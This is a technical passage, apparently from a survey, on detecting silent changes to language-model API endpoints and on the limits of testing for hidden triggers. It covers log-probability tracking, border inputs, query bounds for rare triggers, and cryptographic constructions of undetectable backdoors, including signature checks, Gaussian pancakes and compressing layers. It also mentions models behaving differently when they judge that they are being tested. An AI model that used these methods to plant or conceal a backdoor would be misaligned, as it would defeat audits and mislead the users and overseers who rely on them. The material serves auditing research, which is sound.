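A test that raised only false alarms would score 0.05, so the rank test essentially failed to detect the 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral. It scored much higher, between 0.86 and 0.90, when the endpoint secretly added a jailbreaking prompt. The rank test reduces each answer to one number, so it misses any change that leaves the distribution of that number the same. It also needs the weights of the genuine model, so it works only for open-weight models unless the provider itself runs it.

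### Tracking log-probabilities

An interface that returns log-probabilities allows a much cheaper test. Chauvin and colleagues (2025) send the single letter "x", ask for one token of output and record the highest log-probabilities. They repeat this about ten times before and ten times after a suspected change, then average each token's log-probability over each period. If a token is missing from a list, they give it the lowest value on that list. The test statistic is the mean absolute difference between the two sets of averages. In the three-token example, the averages change from (−0.51, −1.20, −2.30) to (−0.69, −1.20, −1.61), so the statistic is (0.18 + 0 + 0.69)/3 = 0.29. The threshold again comes from shuffling the samples between the two periods.

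The prompt "x" works nearly as well as a longer prompt, even though the letter is unrelated to most changes anyone would make. Accuracy was only about one percentage point higher with the longest prompt tested, at 33 tokens, than with the shortest. The measure-zero argument predicts this, since ordinary changes affect nearly every prompt.

To measure how small a change a test can detect, they built a benchmark called TinyChange. It takes a model and produces 58 altered versions by fine-tuning it for between 1 and 512 steps, removing some of its weights, or adding random noise. They used five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters and measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a test gives a higher score to an altered model than to an unaltered one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. For comparison, they ran Gao and colleagues' test and a simple exam of 100 algebra questions:

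| Test | AUC | Smallest share of weights removed with an AUC of at least 0.9 | Yearly cost of one sample per prompt per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities | 0.915 | 0.1% (the smallest tried) | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 | 6% | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | 50% | $146 |

The costs are based on GPT-4.1's prices. Log-probability tracking and the algebra exam clearly differ in cost, but they can't be ranked confidently on overall accuracy because their 95% confidence intervals overlap widely. Log-probability tracking could also detect a single step of full fine-tuning.

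All three tests performed poorly on changes made with LoRA, a popular method that trains a small add-on instead of all the weights. In a small Qwen model, one LoRA step moved the weights about 3,000 times less, in straight-line distance, than one ordinary training step. Lightweight fine-tuning is therefore harder to detect than ordinary fine-tuning after the same number of steps, although a provider who wanted a noticeable change in behaviour would normally train for much longer.

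They also tracked 189 live endpoints every hour for more than four months in 2025. To avoid false alarms, they counted a change only if the statistic was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. This left 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or about 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these changes, 34 affected open-weight models. They asked four providers to confirm some of the earlier changes. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly. So nobody outside these companies knows how many of the 37 involved the weights.

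### Border inputs

Most endpoints don't return log-probabilities, but sampled tokens can be almost as informative if the prompt is carefully chosen. Chauvin and colleagues (2026) identify the best prompts by analyzing how a small change to the weights affects the next-token distribution.

Let the weights move a small distance ε in direction h. If J is the Jacobian of the logits, the matrix of their rates of change with respect to the weights, the logits move by εa, where a = Jh. At temperature τ, differentiating the softmax formula shows that the probability of token i changes by

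Δp_i = (ε/τ)·p_i·(a_i − ā), where ā = Σ_j p_j a_j

Only differences between the a_i matter, because moving all the logits by the same amount has no effect. To compare the change with the sampling noise, we square each Δp_i, divide by p_i and add up the results:

Σ_i (Δp_i)²/p_i = (ε²/τ²)·Σ_i p_i·(a_i − ā)²

The sum on the right is the variance of a_i when token i is drawn from the model's own distribution. In matrix form it is aᵀΣa, where Σ = diag(p) − ppᵀ is the covariance matrix of the token distribution. Dividing by ε² gives the squared signal-to-noise ratio:

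SNR²(h) = (1/τ²)·hᵀJᵀΣJh

For small changes and many samples, SNR(h) determines how well any test can do. With n samples and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the best possible test has a miss rate of Φ(1.645 − ε√n·SNR(h)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Lowering the miss rate to 5% as well takes about 10.8/(ε²·SNR²(h)) samples.

Lowering the temperature increases the factor 1/τ², but it also concentrates the probability on the top token, which shrinks the variance. If one token leads by a gap g, the others' probabilities fall roughly as exp(−g/τ). This exponential shrinks faster than 1/τ² grows, so SNR² goes to zero. If two tokens tie for first place, each keeps a probability of one half however low the temperature gets. The variance then stays at (a₁ − a₂)²/4, and SNR² grows without limit unless the change moves both logits by exactly the same amount, which has probability zero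 for a random direction.

Suppose there are only two possible tokens and a change of weights raises the first logit by 0.01 relative to the second. The number of samples needed for error rates of 5% is then:

| Temperature | Tied tokens: probability of the first, before → after | Samples needed with a tie | Samples needed if the first token leads by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 → 0.502 | 430,000 | 550,000 |
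| 0.1 | 0.500 → 0.525 | 4,300 | 24 million |
| 0.01 | 0.500 → 0.731 | 43 | About 3 × 10⁴⁴ |

At a temperature of 1, the tester's choice of prompt hardly matters. At 0.01, a tied prompt reveals the change in a few dozen samples, while the other prompt would never reveal it. Chauvin and colleagues call tied prompts border inputs.

Two tokens can have exactly the same logit because computers round logits. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, logits between 16 and 32 are multiples of 0.125, so ties are common. Small fluctuations in the computation then decide which of the tied tokens the model outputs, even at a temperature of zero. To find border inputs, the tester sends thousands of one-token prompts three times each and keeps those that don't always give the same first token. This method found at least one border input for 78% of the 131 commercial endpoints tested.

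The tester then records 50 answers to each of five border inputs as a reference, and later collects three more answers to each. If the weights have changed, the model usually gives the same token every time it gets the same input. Three identical answers to one input are weak evidence of a change, because an unchanged model with two perfectly tied tokens produces them a quarter of the time. But if the five inputs are independent, an unchanged model gives three identical answers to every input only about once in a thousand tests. In practice, Chauvin and colleagues compare the new answers with the reference using the average total variation distance.

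They tested this method on an extended version of TinyChange with nine models and even smaller changes. It reached an AUC of 0.90 at a yearly cost of $2.20, and 0.87 when detecting a single step of fine-tuning. Gao and colleagues' test, adapted to a temperature of zero, reached only 0.61 at a similar cost and 0.88 at $67. The $2.20 covers a complete set of 15 answers every hour, whereas the $0.14 for log-probability tracking covers only one sample an hour. Ten log-probability samples an hour would cost about $1.40, so the real difference is small.

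The researchers also monitored 53 live endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight of them. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of these changes, in which requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 now went to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model with about twice as many parameters. The eight changes amount to about 2.4 per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate in the log-probability survey, but the surveys used different endpoints and thresholds.

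Border inputs rarely carry over from one model to another, so the tester has to search again for every model and often after every change. Two endpoints in the search hid the reasoning they generated before answering, so the researchers never saw the first token. Chauvin points out in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* that, in theory, border inputs should become steadily rarer or more common as the temperature approaches zero, with no jump at zero itself. But many providers' endpoints behave differently at exactly zero, and he doesn't know why.

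Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, avoid the search by using the same prompts for every endpoint, but each check requires 800 requests. They turn the first token of each answer into a vector and compare the distances between vectors within and across checks. They also combine evidence from successive checks instead of treating each one as a new test, which keeps false alarms from accumulating. In trials on their own server, the system detected a new model, a switch to 8-bit weights and a switch of serving software at the next check, but it took 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

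### The noise floor

All these tests have to distinguish a change in weights from the fluctuations in log-probabilities that rounding causes between identical requests. Rounding can make a sum depend on the order of addition. If a computer keeps only three digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 is 100, because each 0.4 is rounded away, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) is 101. A chip can add the same numbers in a different order depending on how many other requests it is processing.

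Averaging helps as long as the fluctuations are independent. Suppose a log-probability fluctuates with a standard deviation of 0.05 and a change of weights shifts its average by 0.01. Detecting the shift with error rates of 5% would take about 540 samples before the change and 540 after. Ten of each would be far too few. Averaging doesn't help if the noise changes. If heavier traffic during the day moves the average by 0.02, collecting more samples only makes the tester more certain of a shift that the weights didn't cause. This is why the survey of live log-probabilities used a strict threshold.

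The noise is sometimes only a minor problem for tests that compare text. When Zhu and colleagues ran the same models on two types of Nvidia GPU, their rank test reported a difference 6% to 9% of the time, close to the intended 5%. But some live endpoints are much noisier. In November 2025, Leshin and colleagues found that DeepInfra's version of the model Kimi K2 triggered an alarm at nearly every check, while the version hosted by Moonshot, which created the model, triggered none. On an endpoint as noisy as DeepInfra's, an alarm is almost no evidence of a new change.

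### A detected change is not a diagnosis

A significant result shows that two distributions differ, but the cause can be trivial. Zhu and colleagues found that the MMD test flagged Hugging Face's version of Mistral 7B every time, while their own test flagged it in only 19% of trials. The endpoint was omitting the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position. When they restored the space, the MMD test flagged the model in only 21% of trials. In December 2025, Leshin and colleagues' system reported a change at the provider Parasail, which confirmed that it had moved the model to different hardware after a machine failed.

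The size of the difference isn't a reliable guide to its importance either. Across pairs of models and endpoints, the MMD explained only about 39% of the variation in how much their accuracy differed on a set of programming problems. A harmless change of style can alter far more tokens than a change that makes the model approve one forbidden request.

To learn what a change does, the tester has to examine the model's behaviour on the tasks that matter. A quick test can at most show when to start looking, not which prompts to try. The prompt "x" reveals ordinary fine-tuning because such fine-tuning affects the model's responses to almost every prompt, but somebody who wants to hide a change will try to keep it from affecting responses to prompts like that.

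## Changes confined to rare inputs

A change can leave a model's answers unchanged on all but a tiny share of inputs. The password neuron behind its clipping neurons is an example. Let S be the set of inputs on which the altered model behaves differently from the original. The trigger mass ε is the probability that an input drawn from the tester's distribution lies in S. The smaller ε is, the longer a tester who draws inputs at random will take, on average, to find an input in S.

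### Counting random queries

One random query misses S with probability 1 − ε, so m independent queries all miss it with probability (1 − ε)^m. This is at most e^(−mε), so the chance of a miss falls to η after about ln(1/η)/ε queries. For η = 5% the logarithm is almost exactly 3, so a 95% chance of detection takes about 3/ε queries:

| Trigger mass | Chance that 10,000 random queries miss it | Queries for 95% detection |
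|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.005% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90.5% | 300,000 |
| 1 in a million | 99.0% | 3 million |
| 1 in a billion | 99.999% | 3 billion |
| One exact ten-token prompt | Almost 100% | 3.6 × 10⁵¹ |

A determined tester can send three million short queries, which takes three and a half days at ten a second. In the last row, the tester draws ten tokens at random from the Llama 3 vocabulary of 128,256, and the search would take about 10³⁸ years even at a million queries a second. If the string worked anywhere in a longer prompt, a random prompt of 1,000 tokens would have 991 places for it, but the search would be only about a thousand times shorter.

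The same arithmetic gives an upper limit on the rate ε of an event that has not occurred in m trials. Solving (1 − ε)^m = 0.05 for ε gives a 95% upper limit of about 3/m. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons who have never seen a particular complication. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies it to AdvBench, a public set of 520 adversarial prompts. A model that gives no harmful answer to any of them could still, at 95% confidence, have a harmful-answer rate as high as 0.57%, or one in 174.

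Even that figure assumes that the prompts are independent, but benchmark writers often produce many variations on one template. If each template has 25 prompts and the correlation between their results is 0.1, Kaur divides the sample size by 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4. The 520 prompts are then equivalent to about 153 independent ones, and the upper limit rises to roughly 2%. The calculation also assumes that an input in S always brings out the changed behaviour. If it does so only one time in ten, the tester needs about ten times as many queries.

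### Why a trusted copy doesn't shorten the search

Ordinary fine-tuning affects almost every prompt, so comparing an endpoint with a reference reveals it quickly. When the two models agree exactly outside S, their answers to any input outside S come from the same distribution, and comparing them gives the tester no evidence of a change. A set of m comparisons can therefore distinguish an altered endpoint from an honest one only if at least one query lands in S, which still has probability 1 − (1 − ε)^m.

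A reference does help the tester recognise when an input has triggered the change. For example, if a trigger makes a travel assistant recommend one hotel instead of another, either answer looks innocent, and the tester can notice the change only by comparing the two.

Engineers who test software and network protocols face the same problem, even when they have a complete specification of the correct behaviour. *Completeness of FSM Test Suites Reconsidered* (Vaandrager, Fiterău-Broștean and Melse, 2024) explains why no finite set of tests can be complete for a machine that takes inputs one after another. If the longest test has N inputs, a faulty machine can follow the specification for N steps and depart from it on the next. In 1956, Edward Moore discussed combination-lock machines, which reveal a fault only after one particular input sequence. Testers therefore have to start from a fault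 domain, a list of the faults they consider possible, and their tests can be complete only for those faults.

Making the changed model agree exactly with the original outside S takes some care. Training a backdoor into a language model in the usual way would probably also shift the log-probabilities on unrelated prompts, and a tester with a reference could notice that without finding the trigger. But if the interface returns only hard labels or rounds its scores, small shifts may never appear in the answers.

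### Rare in testing, common in use

Trigger mass depends on the input distribution, which can differ between testing and deployment. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car that its developers rarely tested in snow, and a customer who lives where it snows on nearly every trip. Suppose the trigger mass is ε in testing and δ in deployment. How well can a passive tester, who draws m inputs from the test distribution, estimate the harm the model will do in deployment?

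Srivastava answers by comparing a safe model with an unsafe one, measuring harm by a loss between 0 and 1. The safe model has an average loss of ℓ₀ everywhere. The unsafe model behaves identically outside S but has an average loss of ℓ₁ on inputs in S. With L = |ℓ₁ − ℓ₀|, the two models' average losses in deployment differ by at least δL.

Now suppose that the tester faces one of these models, each with probability one half. A single test answer can differ only if the input lies in S, so the total variation distance between the two models' answers is at most ε. After m independent queries, any rule for guessing which model it is will be wrong with probability at least (1 − ε)^m/2. An estimate of the loss also amounts to such a guess, because it falls on one side or the other of the midpoint between the two true values. An estimate on the wrong side is off by at least δL/2. Multiplying the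 probability by the size of the error gives a lower bound on the expected error, for whichever model is worse for the tester:

error ≥ (δL/4)(1 − ε)^m

For ε = 0.00001 and m = 10,000, (1 − ε)^m is 0.905 and the bound is 0.226·δL. Suppose the car makes a serious mistake on half of all snowy trips and on no others, so L = 0.5, and the customer always drives in snow, so δ = 1. After 10,000 test drives, the tester's estimate of the customer's risk still has an expected error of at least 0.113 in one of the two cases, where the true risk is 0 in one and 0.5 in the other.

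This bound can be doubled to (δL/2)(1 − ε)^m, or 0.226 for the car, because any estimate's distances from the two values add up to at least δL. A tester who made no test drives and always answered 0.25 would be off by 0.25, so the 10,000 drives reduce the unavoidable error by at most a tenth. After 300,000 drives, (1 − ε)^m falls to 0.05 and the bound to about 0.012.

If nothing is known about how testing relates to deployment, a clean test result puts no upper limit on the harm in deployment. Kaur illustrates this with a region of inputs that is arbitrarily unlikely in the test and almost certain in use. Srivastava's theorem is also about the worst model somebody could build, and it provides no evidence that models from ordinary training behave this way.

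Rare behaviour can also escape a test when test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, because deployment involves so many more queries. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluation sets usually contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. If each query has a one-in-a-million chance of triggering the change, 10,000 test queries would miss it with a probability of 99%, and a billion user queries would trigger it about a thousand times.

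### Testers who choose their queries

A tester who can choose inputs can test rare ones, such as snow, without waiting for them to appear, so the passive bound no longer applies. To defeat such a tester, Srivastava spreads the trigger set so evenly that no query is better than any other.

The construction uses a hash function h, which assigns each input a random-looking number between 0 and 1. The trigger set consists of all inputs with h(x) < ε. To compute h, the construction treats the input as a number x, evaluates a polynomial with m secret random coefficients at x, takes the remainder after division by a large prime q, and divides that remainder by q. With m = 2, the polynomial is a straight line, a₁x + a₀. If its value at one point is known, every value at any other point is still equally likely, because exactly one line passes through the known point and each possible second point.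 With m coefficients, knowing the values at m − 1 points likewise gives no information about the value at any other point.

So whatever the tester has seen, a new query lands in the trigger set with probability ε (up to a tiny rounding from q), and m queries find it with probability at most mε. For ε = 0.00001 and m = 10,000, this bound is 10%, compared with 9.5% for random sampling, so choosing queries cleverly barely helps against a trigger set like this.

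Srivastava turns this into a bound on the estimation error. The hash scatters triggers evenly over deployment inputs as well, so on average the unsafe model's loss in deployment is only εL higher than the safe model's. If no query hits the trigger set, which has a probability of at least 1 − mε, the tester has no evidence either way. The result is

error ≥ (εL/4)(1 − mε)

With the same numbers, the adaptive bound is 0.00000225·L. The passive bound was 0.226·L for δ = 1, about 100,000 times as large. The adaptive bound is of order ε because the harm is of order ε, and a tester who declared every model safe would be off by at most εL on average. The bound therefore gives no reason to fear a large hidden risk in deployment. For somebody who only wants to know whether the weights have changed, the useful part of the argument is that the chance of finding out is at most mε.

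For a large gap between ε and δ, deployment inputs must fall in the trigger set more often than the tester's inputs do. Srivastava achieves this gap against adaptive testers only by adding a cryptographic assumption. Each input is a pair (x, π) and is a trigger if f(π) = x, where f is a function that nobody can feasibly reverse without a secret key. Whoever supplies the deployment inputs has the key and can find a matching π for every x, so δ = 1. For a random pair of n-bit strings, ε is 2^(−n). The tester must also be unable to compute f, since otherwise they could pick any π and compute the matching x. Triggers based on digital signatures don't have this weakness.

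The secret matters more here than the cryptography. If every deployment input began with the same random 64-bit password, δ would also be 1, and a million guesses would have a probability of only about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ of finding it. The practical advantage of using the function f is that each x has its own π, so there is no single password to leak.

### A list of likely triggers

As with the password neuron, a tester without a clue may have to try every string. Angluin (1988) proves in *Queries and Concept Learning* that choosing guesses cleverly doesn't help in the worst case, because each "no" eliminates only one string and an opponent can answer "no" for as long as possible.

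Knowing something about the trigger reduces the number of candidates to test. If it is one of 1,000 known phrases, 1,000 queries are enough to try them all, at least when one answer shows whether a phrase works. The number of queries cannot be much lower. *Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) studies agents that behave unusually in one of M places and shows, without relying on cryptography, that n exact queries identify the right place with probability at most (n + 1)/M. For 1,000 candidates, a 95% chance of success therefore requires at least 949 queries.

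If a single query can test b candidates at once, the limit becomes (nb + 1)/M. A tester could pack 100 candidate phrases into each prompt and cover the list in ten prompts. Someone planting the trigger could counter this by making it work only when it appears alone in the prompt.

Detection takes more queries when they return only sampled answers. Suppose the right phrase shifts the next-token probabilities from p = (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) to q = (0.50, 0.30, 0.20), as in the first section's example. Shihab and colleagues measure the evidence in one sample by the Kullback–Leibler divergence β = Σ p_i ln(p_i/q_i), which is 0.040 here. Their proof implies that reducing the sum of the two error rates to one third takes at least 8M/(9β) samples, where M is the number of possible phrases. For 1,000 phrases, that is about 22,000 samples.

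Protocol testers have a more flexible kind of list. Vaandrager and colleagues assume that every faulty state lies within k steps of some common scenario, and their study of real implementations of protocols such as TLS and SSH suggests that this is often reasonable. For a language model, the equivalent would be to start from typical conversations and try short additions to each. This might find a carelessly chosen trigger, but someone who knows the tester's assumption can choose a trigger more than k steps from any typical conversation.

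A good search method can provide as much evidence as thousands of random prompts. Kaur gives an illustrative example of a red-team campaign that would find harmful behaviour in 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it finds nothing, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. Getting the same reduction from random prompts would take about 4,400 answers, all harmless, if an unsafe model gave a harmful answer once in 1,000 prompts and an acceptable one once in 2,000. To establish the 90% figure, though, the tester has to try the campaign on models with known problems, and it may not work as well on a model that misbehaves only when the prompt contains a secret string.

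### Triggers that respond to near misses

A tester who could send any real numbers as input needed only one query per digit to find the password neuron's password. Similarly, if each correct token of the ten-token trigger slightly changed the output, a tester could find the tokens one at a time, in at most 1.3 million queries instead of about 10⁵¹.

In *What Response Marginals Miss*, Hwang and Seok (2026) show that the labels a tester sees after wrong guesses can greatly affect how many queries it takes to find a backdoor's trigger. They construct families of backdoored classifiers in which each classifier has a different trigger from a known list, and the tester sees the label that each guess produces. In one family, the labels for wrong guesses reveal the binary digits of the right trigger's number, and 5 queries are enough for 48 candidates. In another, each label is just as frequent for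 every guess, but the labels are arranged so that a wrong guess may eliminate only one candidate, and the search takes 15 queries. If the tester learns only whether a guess worked, the search takes 47 queries in both families. Hwang and Seok got the same query counts with trained image classifiers.

Trained triggers are often imprecise enough that random queries can set them off. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) reports that language-model backdoors with one-word triggers also fired on 0.8% to 1.2% of 5,000 ordinary queries, those with two-word triggers on 0.2% to 0.3%, and those with five-word triggers on 0.1%. By the 3/ε rule, a tester would need about 300, 1,000 or 3,000 ordinary queries, respectively, to set one off. Attackers can also train the model to ignore inputs that nearly match the trigger, using a method that Hwang and Seok cite.

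A tester can forecast failures that have not happened yet if the behaviour varies gradually between prompts. Jones and colleagues estimate the probability of an unwanted answer for each test prompt, however small, and extrapolate from the ten highest values. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. This method fails against an exact trigger because the altered model has the same probabilities as the original on prompts outside S, so the extrapolation gives the same forecast for both models.

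### Samples from deployment

Testing on inputs from deployment replaces ε with δ. In the snow example, five trips in the customer's region would have a 97% chance of revealing at least one serious mistake.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a test of this approach on about 1.3 million conversations. The company takes past conversations, removes the old model's last answer and has a new model write another. The method can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would have about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

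Outsiders rarely have such data, though a business can replay its own saved prompts. When OpenAI used 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, to estimate how often unwanted behaviour occurs, its estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when it used recent private data.

Realistic inputs matter most when the changed behaviour depends on whether the model classifies the conversation as a test. GPT-5.2 classified almost all the traditional tests as evaluations, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. A change that took effect only when the model did not classify the conversation as a test would have an ε close to zero on those traditional tests and a δ of about 95%. Replayed conversations would expose it almost at once. They would not reveal a secret trigger that an attacker saves for a single occasion, because no past conversation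 contains it.

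## Backdoors hidden by cryptography

If the trigger is one secret string, anyone who can read the weights of the password neuron learns the string, and anyone who sees one triggering input can reuse it. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) avoid both weaknesses by using a digital signature instead of a password. They prove that a tester who found even one affected input would have forged a signature, which cryptographers believe nobody can do in a reasonable time.

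### How signatures work

A digital signature lets somebody prove that a message comes from them. They generate two matching keys, keep the signing key secret and publish the verification key. They use the signing key to compute a signature σ for a message m, and anyone with the verification key can check whether σ is valid for m. Software companies sign updates so that phones can check their source without storing the signing key.

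A signature scheme is secure if no efficient algorithm without the signing key can produce a valid signature for a new message, except with negligible probability. This must hold even if the algorithm has seen signatures for many other messages of its choice.

Cryptographers can build such schemes from any one-way function, a function f that is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. In the one-bit version of Leslie Lamport's 1979 scheme, the signer picks two random secrets, s₀ and s₁, and publishes f(s₀) and f(s₁). To sign the bit 0, they reveal s₀, and anyone can check that applying f to it gives the published value. To forge a signature for 1, someone would have to reverse f to find an input that maps to f(s₁). The signer can use each pair of secrets only once, but later schemes removed this restriction.

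### Finding an affected input would mean forging a signature

Goldwasser and colleagues define a backdoor as a pair of algorithms. The first trains a binary classifier and produces a secret key. The second uses the key to change any input slightly so that the classifier gives it the opposite label. In their example, a bank orders a loan classifier from an outside company, which could then sell rejected customers a small change to their application that guarantees approval.

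The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient distinguisher has more than a negligible advantage in telling the backdoored model h̃ from an honestly trained one. Undetectability is black-box if this holds for distinguishers that can only query the model, and white-box if it holds even for those that can read all the weights.

The black-box theorem holds for every training procedure and assumes only that one-way functions exist. The proof starts from an honestly trained model h and divides each input into a main part w, a single bit y and n further bits σ:

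h̃(w, y, σ) = (−1)^y if σ is a valid signature of (w, y), and h(w, y, σ) otherwise

Whoever has the signing key can control the output for any w by choosing y and signing (w, y). This changes at most n + 1 bits of the input, or about 0.05% of a million-bit input if n is 500.

Suppose an efficient tester could find an input on which h̃ and h differ. By the definition of h̃, that input would contain a valid signature. A forger who knew only the verification key could therefore train h, build h̃ from it, run the tester on the two models and read the signature off the input the tester found. No efficient forger can succeed with more than negligible probability, so no efficient tester can either.

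The forger has both models, so the argument still holds if the tester can query both. As with other rare triggers, a trusted reference doesn't shorten the search. If no forger with the tester's resources could succeed with probability above 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the sum of the tester's false-alarm and miss rates is at least 1 − 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Unlike the query counts for rare triggers, this bound applies to any efficient search strategy, including searching the weights of h̃ for clues to affected inputs.

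### Triggers that nobody can copy

Goldwasser and colleagues also describe a simpler backdoor without signatures. It triggers when n checksums of the input match a secret n-bit code, which happens by chance with probability 2⁻ⁿ. But anyone who knows how to compute the checksums can recover the code from a single leaked example and then trigger the backdoor with other inputs. The signature version avoids this weakness because a signature is valid only for its own message and doesn't help anyone produce a signature for another.

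They call this property non-replicability and define it by comparing two attackers who both have the model h̃. Only one of the attackers can also request triggering versions of any inputs. The backdoor is non-replicable if these examples give that attacker at most a negligible advantage over the other in producing a new pair of nearby inputs with different labels. The definition has to be comparative because many classifiers have such pairs even without a backdoor, and anyone might find one without the key. It also excludes pairs that reuse a triggering input the attacker has already received.

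In the proof, the attacker without examples generates a fresh pair of keys, puts the new verification key into the model and makes the examples themselves. Any new pair of inputs they then find must exploit an ordinary weakness of the classifier, because otherwise it would contain a forged signature. The pair therefore also works against the original h̃.

If the bank finds ten manipulated applications in its records, it can use a trusted copy of the model to show that the classifier treats them differently than the copy does, which proves that somebody changed the classifier. But those ten applications would not help the bank construct another manipulated application.

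### Traces in the weights

This construction is not designed to hide the signature check from someone who can read the weights. The altered network contains a component that runs alongside the original and does not change the output for any input the inspector can produce. The component also has to carry out exact logical steps, which would look odd among weights from ordinary training. Goldwasser and colleagues show that for some signature schemes a four-layer network can check the signature, so the altered network needn't be deeper than the original. They think such a network would look more natural but could not prove that nobody would notice it.

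An inspector who found the component could extract the verification key and use it to screen incoming inputs for valid signatures, but couldn't produce a triggering input to find out what the backdoor was for.

### Hiding a backdoor in random numbers

For a white-box guarantee, Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) turn to a much simpler method called random Fourier features. It produces a network with one hidden layer of cosine units:

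h(x) = sign(Σ_i w_i·cos(2π(g_i·x + b_i)))

The training procedure draws the vectors g_i from a normal distribution and the numbers b_i uniformly between 0 and 1. It then learns only the output weights w_i.

An attacker can instead pick a secret vector s and draw the g_i so that every product g_i·s is very close to a half-integer, such as 0.5 or 2.5. Adding s to an input then shifts each cosine by half a period, plus some whole periods, which reverses its sign. Here is a network with two units whose output weights are 0.8 and 0.6:

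| Unit | g_i·x + b_i | Cosine for x | g_i·s | Cosine for x + s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.809 | 2.5 | −0.809 |
| 2 | 0.3 | −0.309 | −1.5 | 0.309 |

The weighted sum changes from 0.46 to −0.46, so the label flips. The same s works for every input that isn't extremely close to the decision boundary, and only a small share of its coordinates need to be nonzero.

The attacker's vectors lie in thin parallel layers, which cryptographers call Gaussian pancakes. Somebody who knows s can see the layers by computing the products g_i·s. Without s, telling these vectors from ones drawn from an ordinary normal distribution is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The theorem assumes that at least one of two such problems is hard even for quantum computers, as does much of post-quantum cryptography. An efficient test for backdoored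 networks would contradict this assumption, because somebody could take vectors of unknown origin, train output weights on top of them and apply the test to find out whether the vectors were layered.

The attacker runs the prescribed training procedure on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Even a mathematical proof that the training ran correctly would therefore not expose the backdoor, unless the client supplied the random numbers or could verify where they came from.

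Although the construction hides the backdoor very well, it gives the owner no exclusive power. Subtracting an input from its triggering version gives s, so a single example reveals the key. Bogdanov and colleagues also report that an efficient attacker without the key can find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides.

### A backdoor that is almost absent from the weights

The 2026 result by Bogdanov and colleagues, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, covers feedforward networks with many layers, written as F(x) = g(Ax), under three restrictions. The input x is a list of n integers from a bounded range. The matrix A contains normally distributed random numbers that training never changes, and it compresses the n inputs into a much smaller number, m. The remaining layers, g, must be bi-Lipschitz, which means they stretch or shrink the distance between any two points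 by no more than fixed factors. Ordinary ReLU does not meet this condition for negative inputs, but leaky ReLU meets it because, like PReLU, it gives negative inputs a small slope, such as 0.01.

The key is a list z of n numbers, each 1 or −1, for which Az is almost zero. The network therefore gives nearly the same output for x and x + z, although the two inputs differ in every coordinate. This is the reverse of the backdoors in the 2022 paper, which make similar inputs produce different answers. In a system that compares images, for example, the key holder could make two different pictures match.

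Honest networks have such lists too. A maps all 2ⁿ possible lists into m dimensions, so some land very close to zero. Under standard assumptions about lattices, nobody can find one efficiently by starting from A. The attacker instead starts from z and draws a matrix to fit it. The result is almost a typical random matrix, and differs mainly in that the attacker knows z.

The remaining difference arises because each row of the attacker's matrix has almost no component in the direction of z. If n is 10,000 and m is 100, the squares of an honest matrix's entries add up to 1,000,000 on average, with a standard deviation of about 1,414. For the attacker's matrix, the average is about 999,900. A tester who used this sum to judge one network would be right about 51.4% of the time, by a normal approximation. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that the total variation distance is at most on the order of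 √(m/n), up to a logarithmic factor, so no test of a single network can do much better, however long it runs. A tester with about 2,200 networks from the same trainer, each with its own z, could combine their sums and get both error rates down to 5%.

They measure the key's advantage by dividing the smallest output difference that an efficient search can find by the largest difference between the outputs for x and x + z. This ratio grows roughly as 2^(n/m), which is about 10³⁰ in the example. But leaky ReLU with a slope of 0.01 can reduce it by a factor of 100 per layer. Ignoring constant factors and assuming that the other weight matrices preserve distances, the guaranteed ratio is about ten million for ten layers. For fifteen layers it is below one, so the theorem no longer guarantees any advantage.

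In one experiment with n = 100 and m = 10, the planted list gave a vector Az of length 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰, while the best of three search methods only reached a length of 0.03. But the statistical guarantee doesn't cover planted vectors that short, and the researchers leave open whether an efficient test could detect them. They also backdoored a small network for clothing images, which compresses 784 pixels into 256 numbers. For that network, √(m/n) is 0.57 and 2^(n/m) is only about 8, so the theorem guarantees very little.

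The constructions protect against different testers:

| Construction | Can a tester with all the weights detect it? | Does comparison with a trusted copy reveal it? | Does one example reveal the key? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check | Possibly | Not through queries | No |
| Random Fourier features | Not efficiently | Yes | Yes |
| Compressing first layer | Barely, even with unlimited time | Yes | Yes |

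A client who ordered a new model usually has no trusted copy of it, but a user who suspects that a provider has replaced an existing model may have a trusted copy of the original.

A trainer can also use the last construction to prove that they made a model, by revealing z. Anyone can then check with two queries that the model gives nearly the same output for z and for a list of zeros.

### Judging one input at a time

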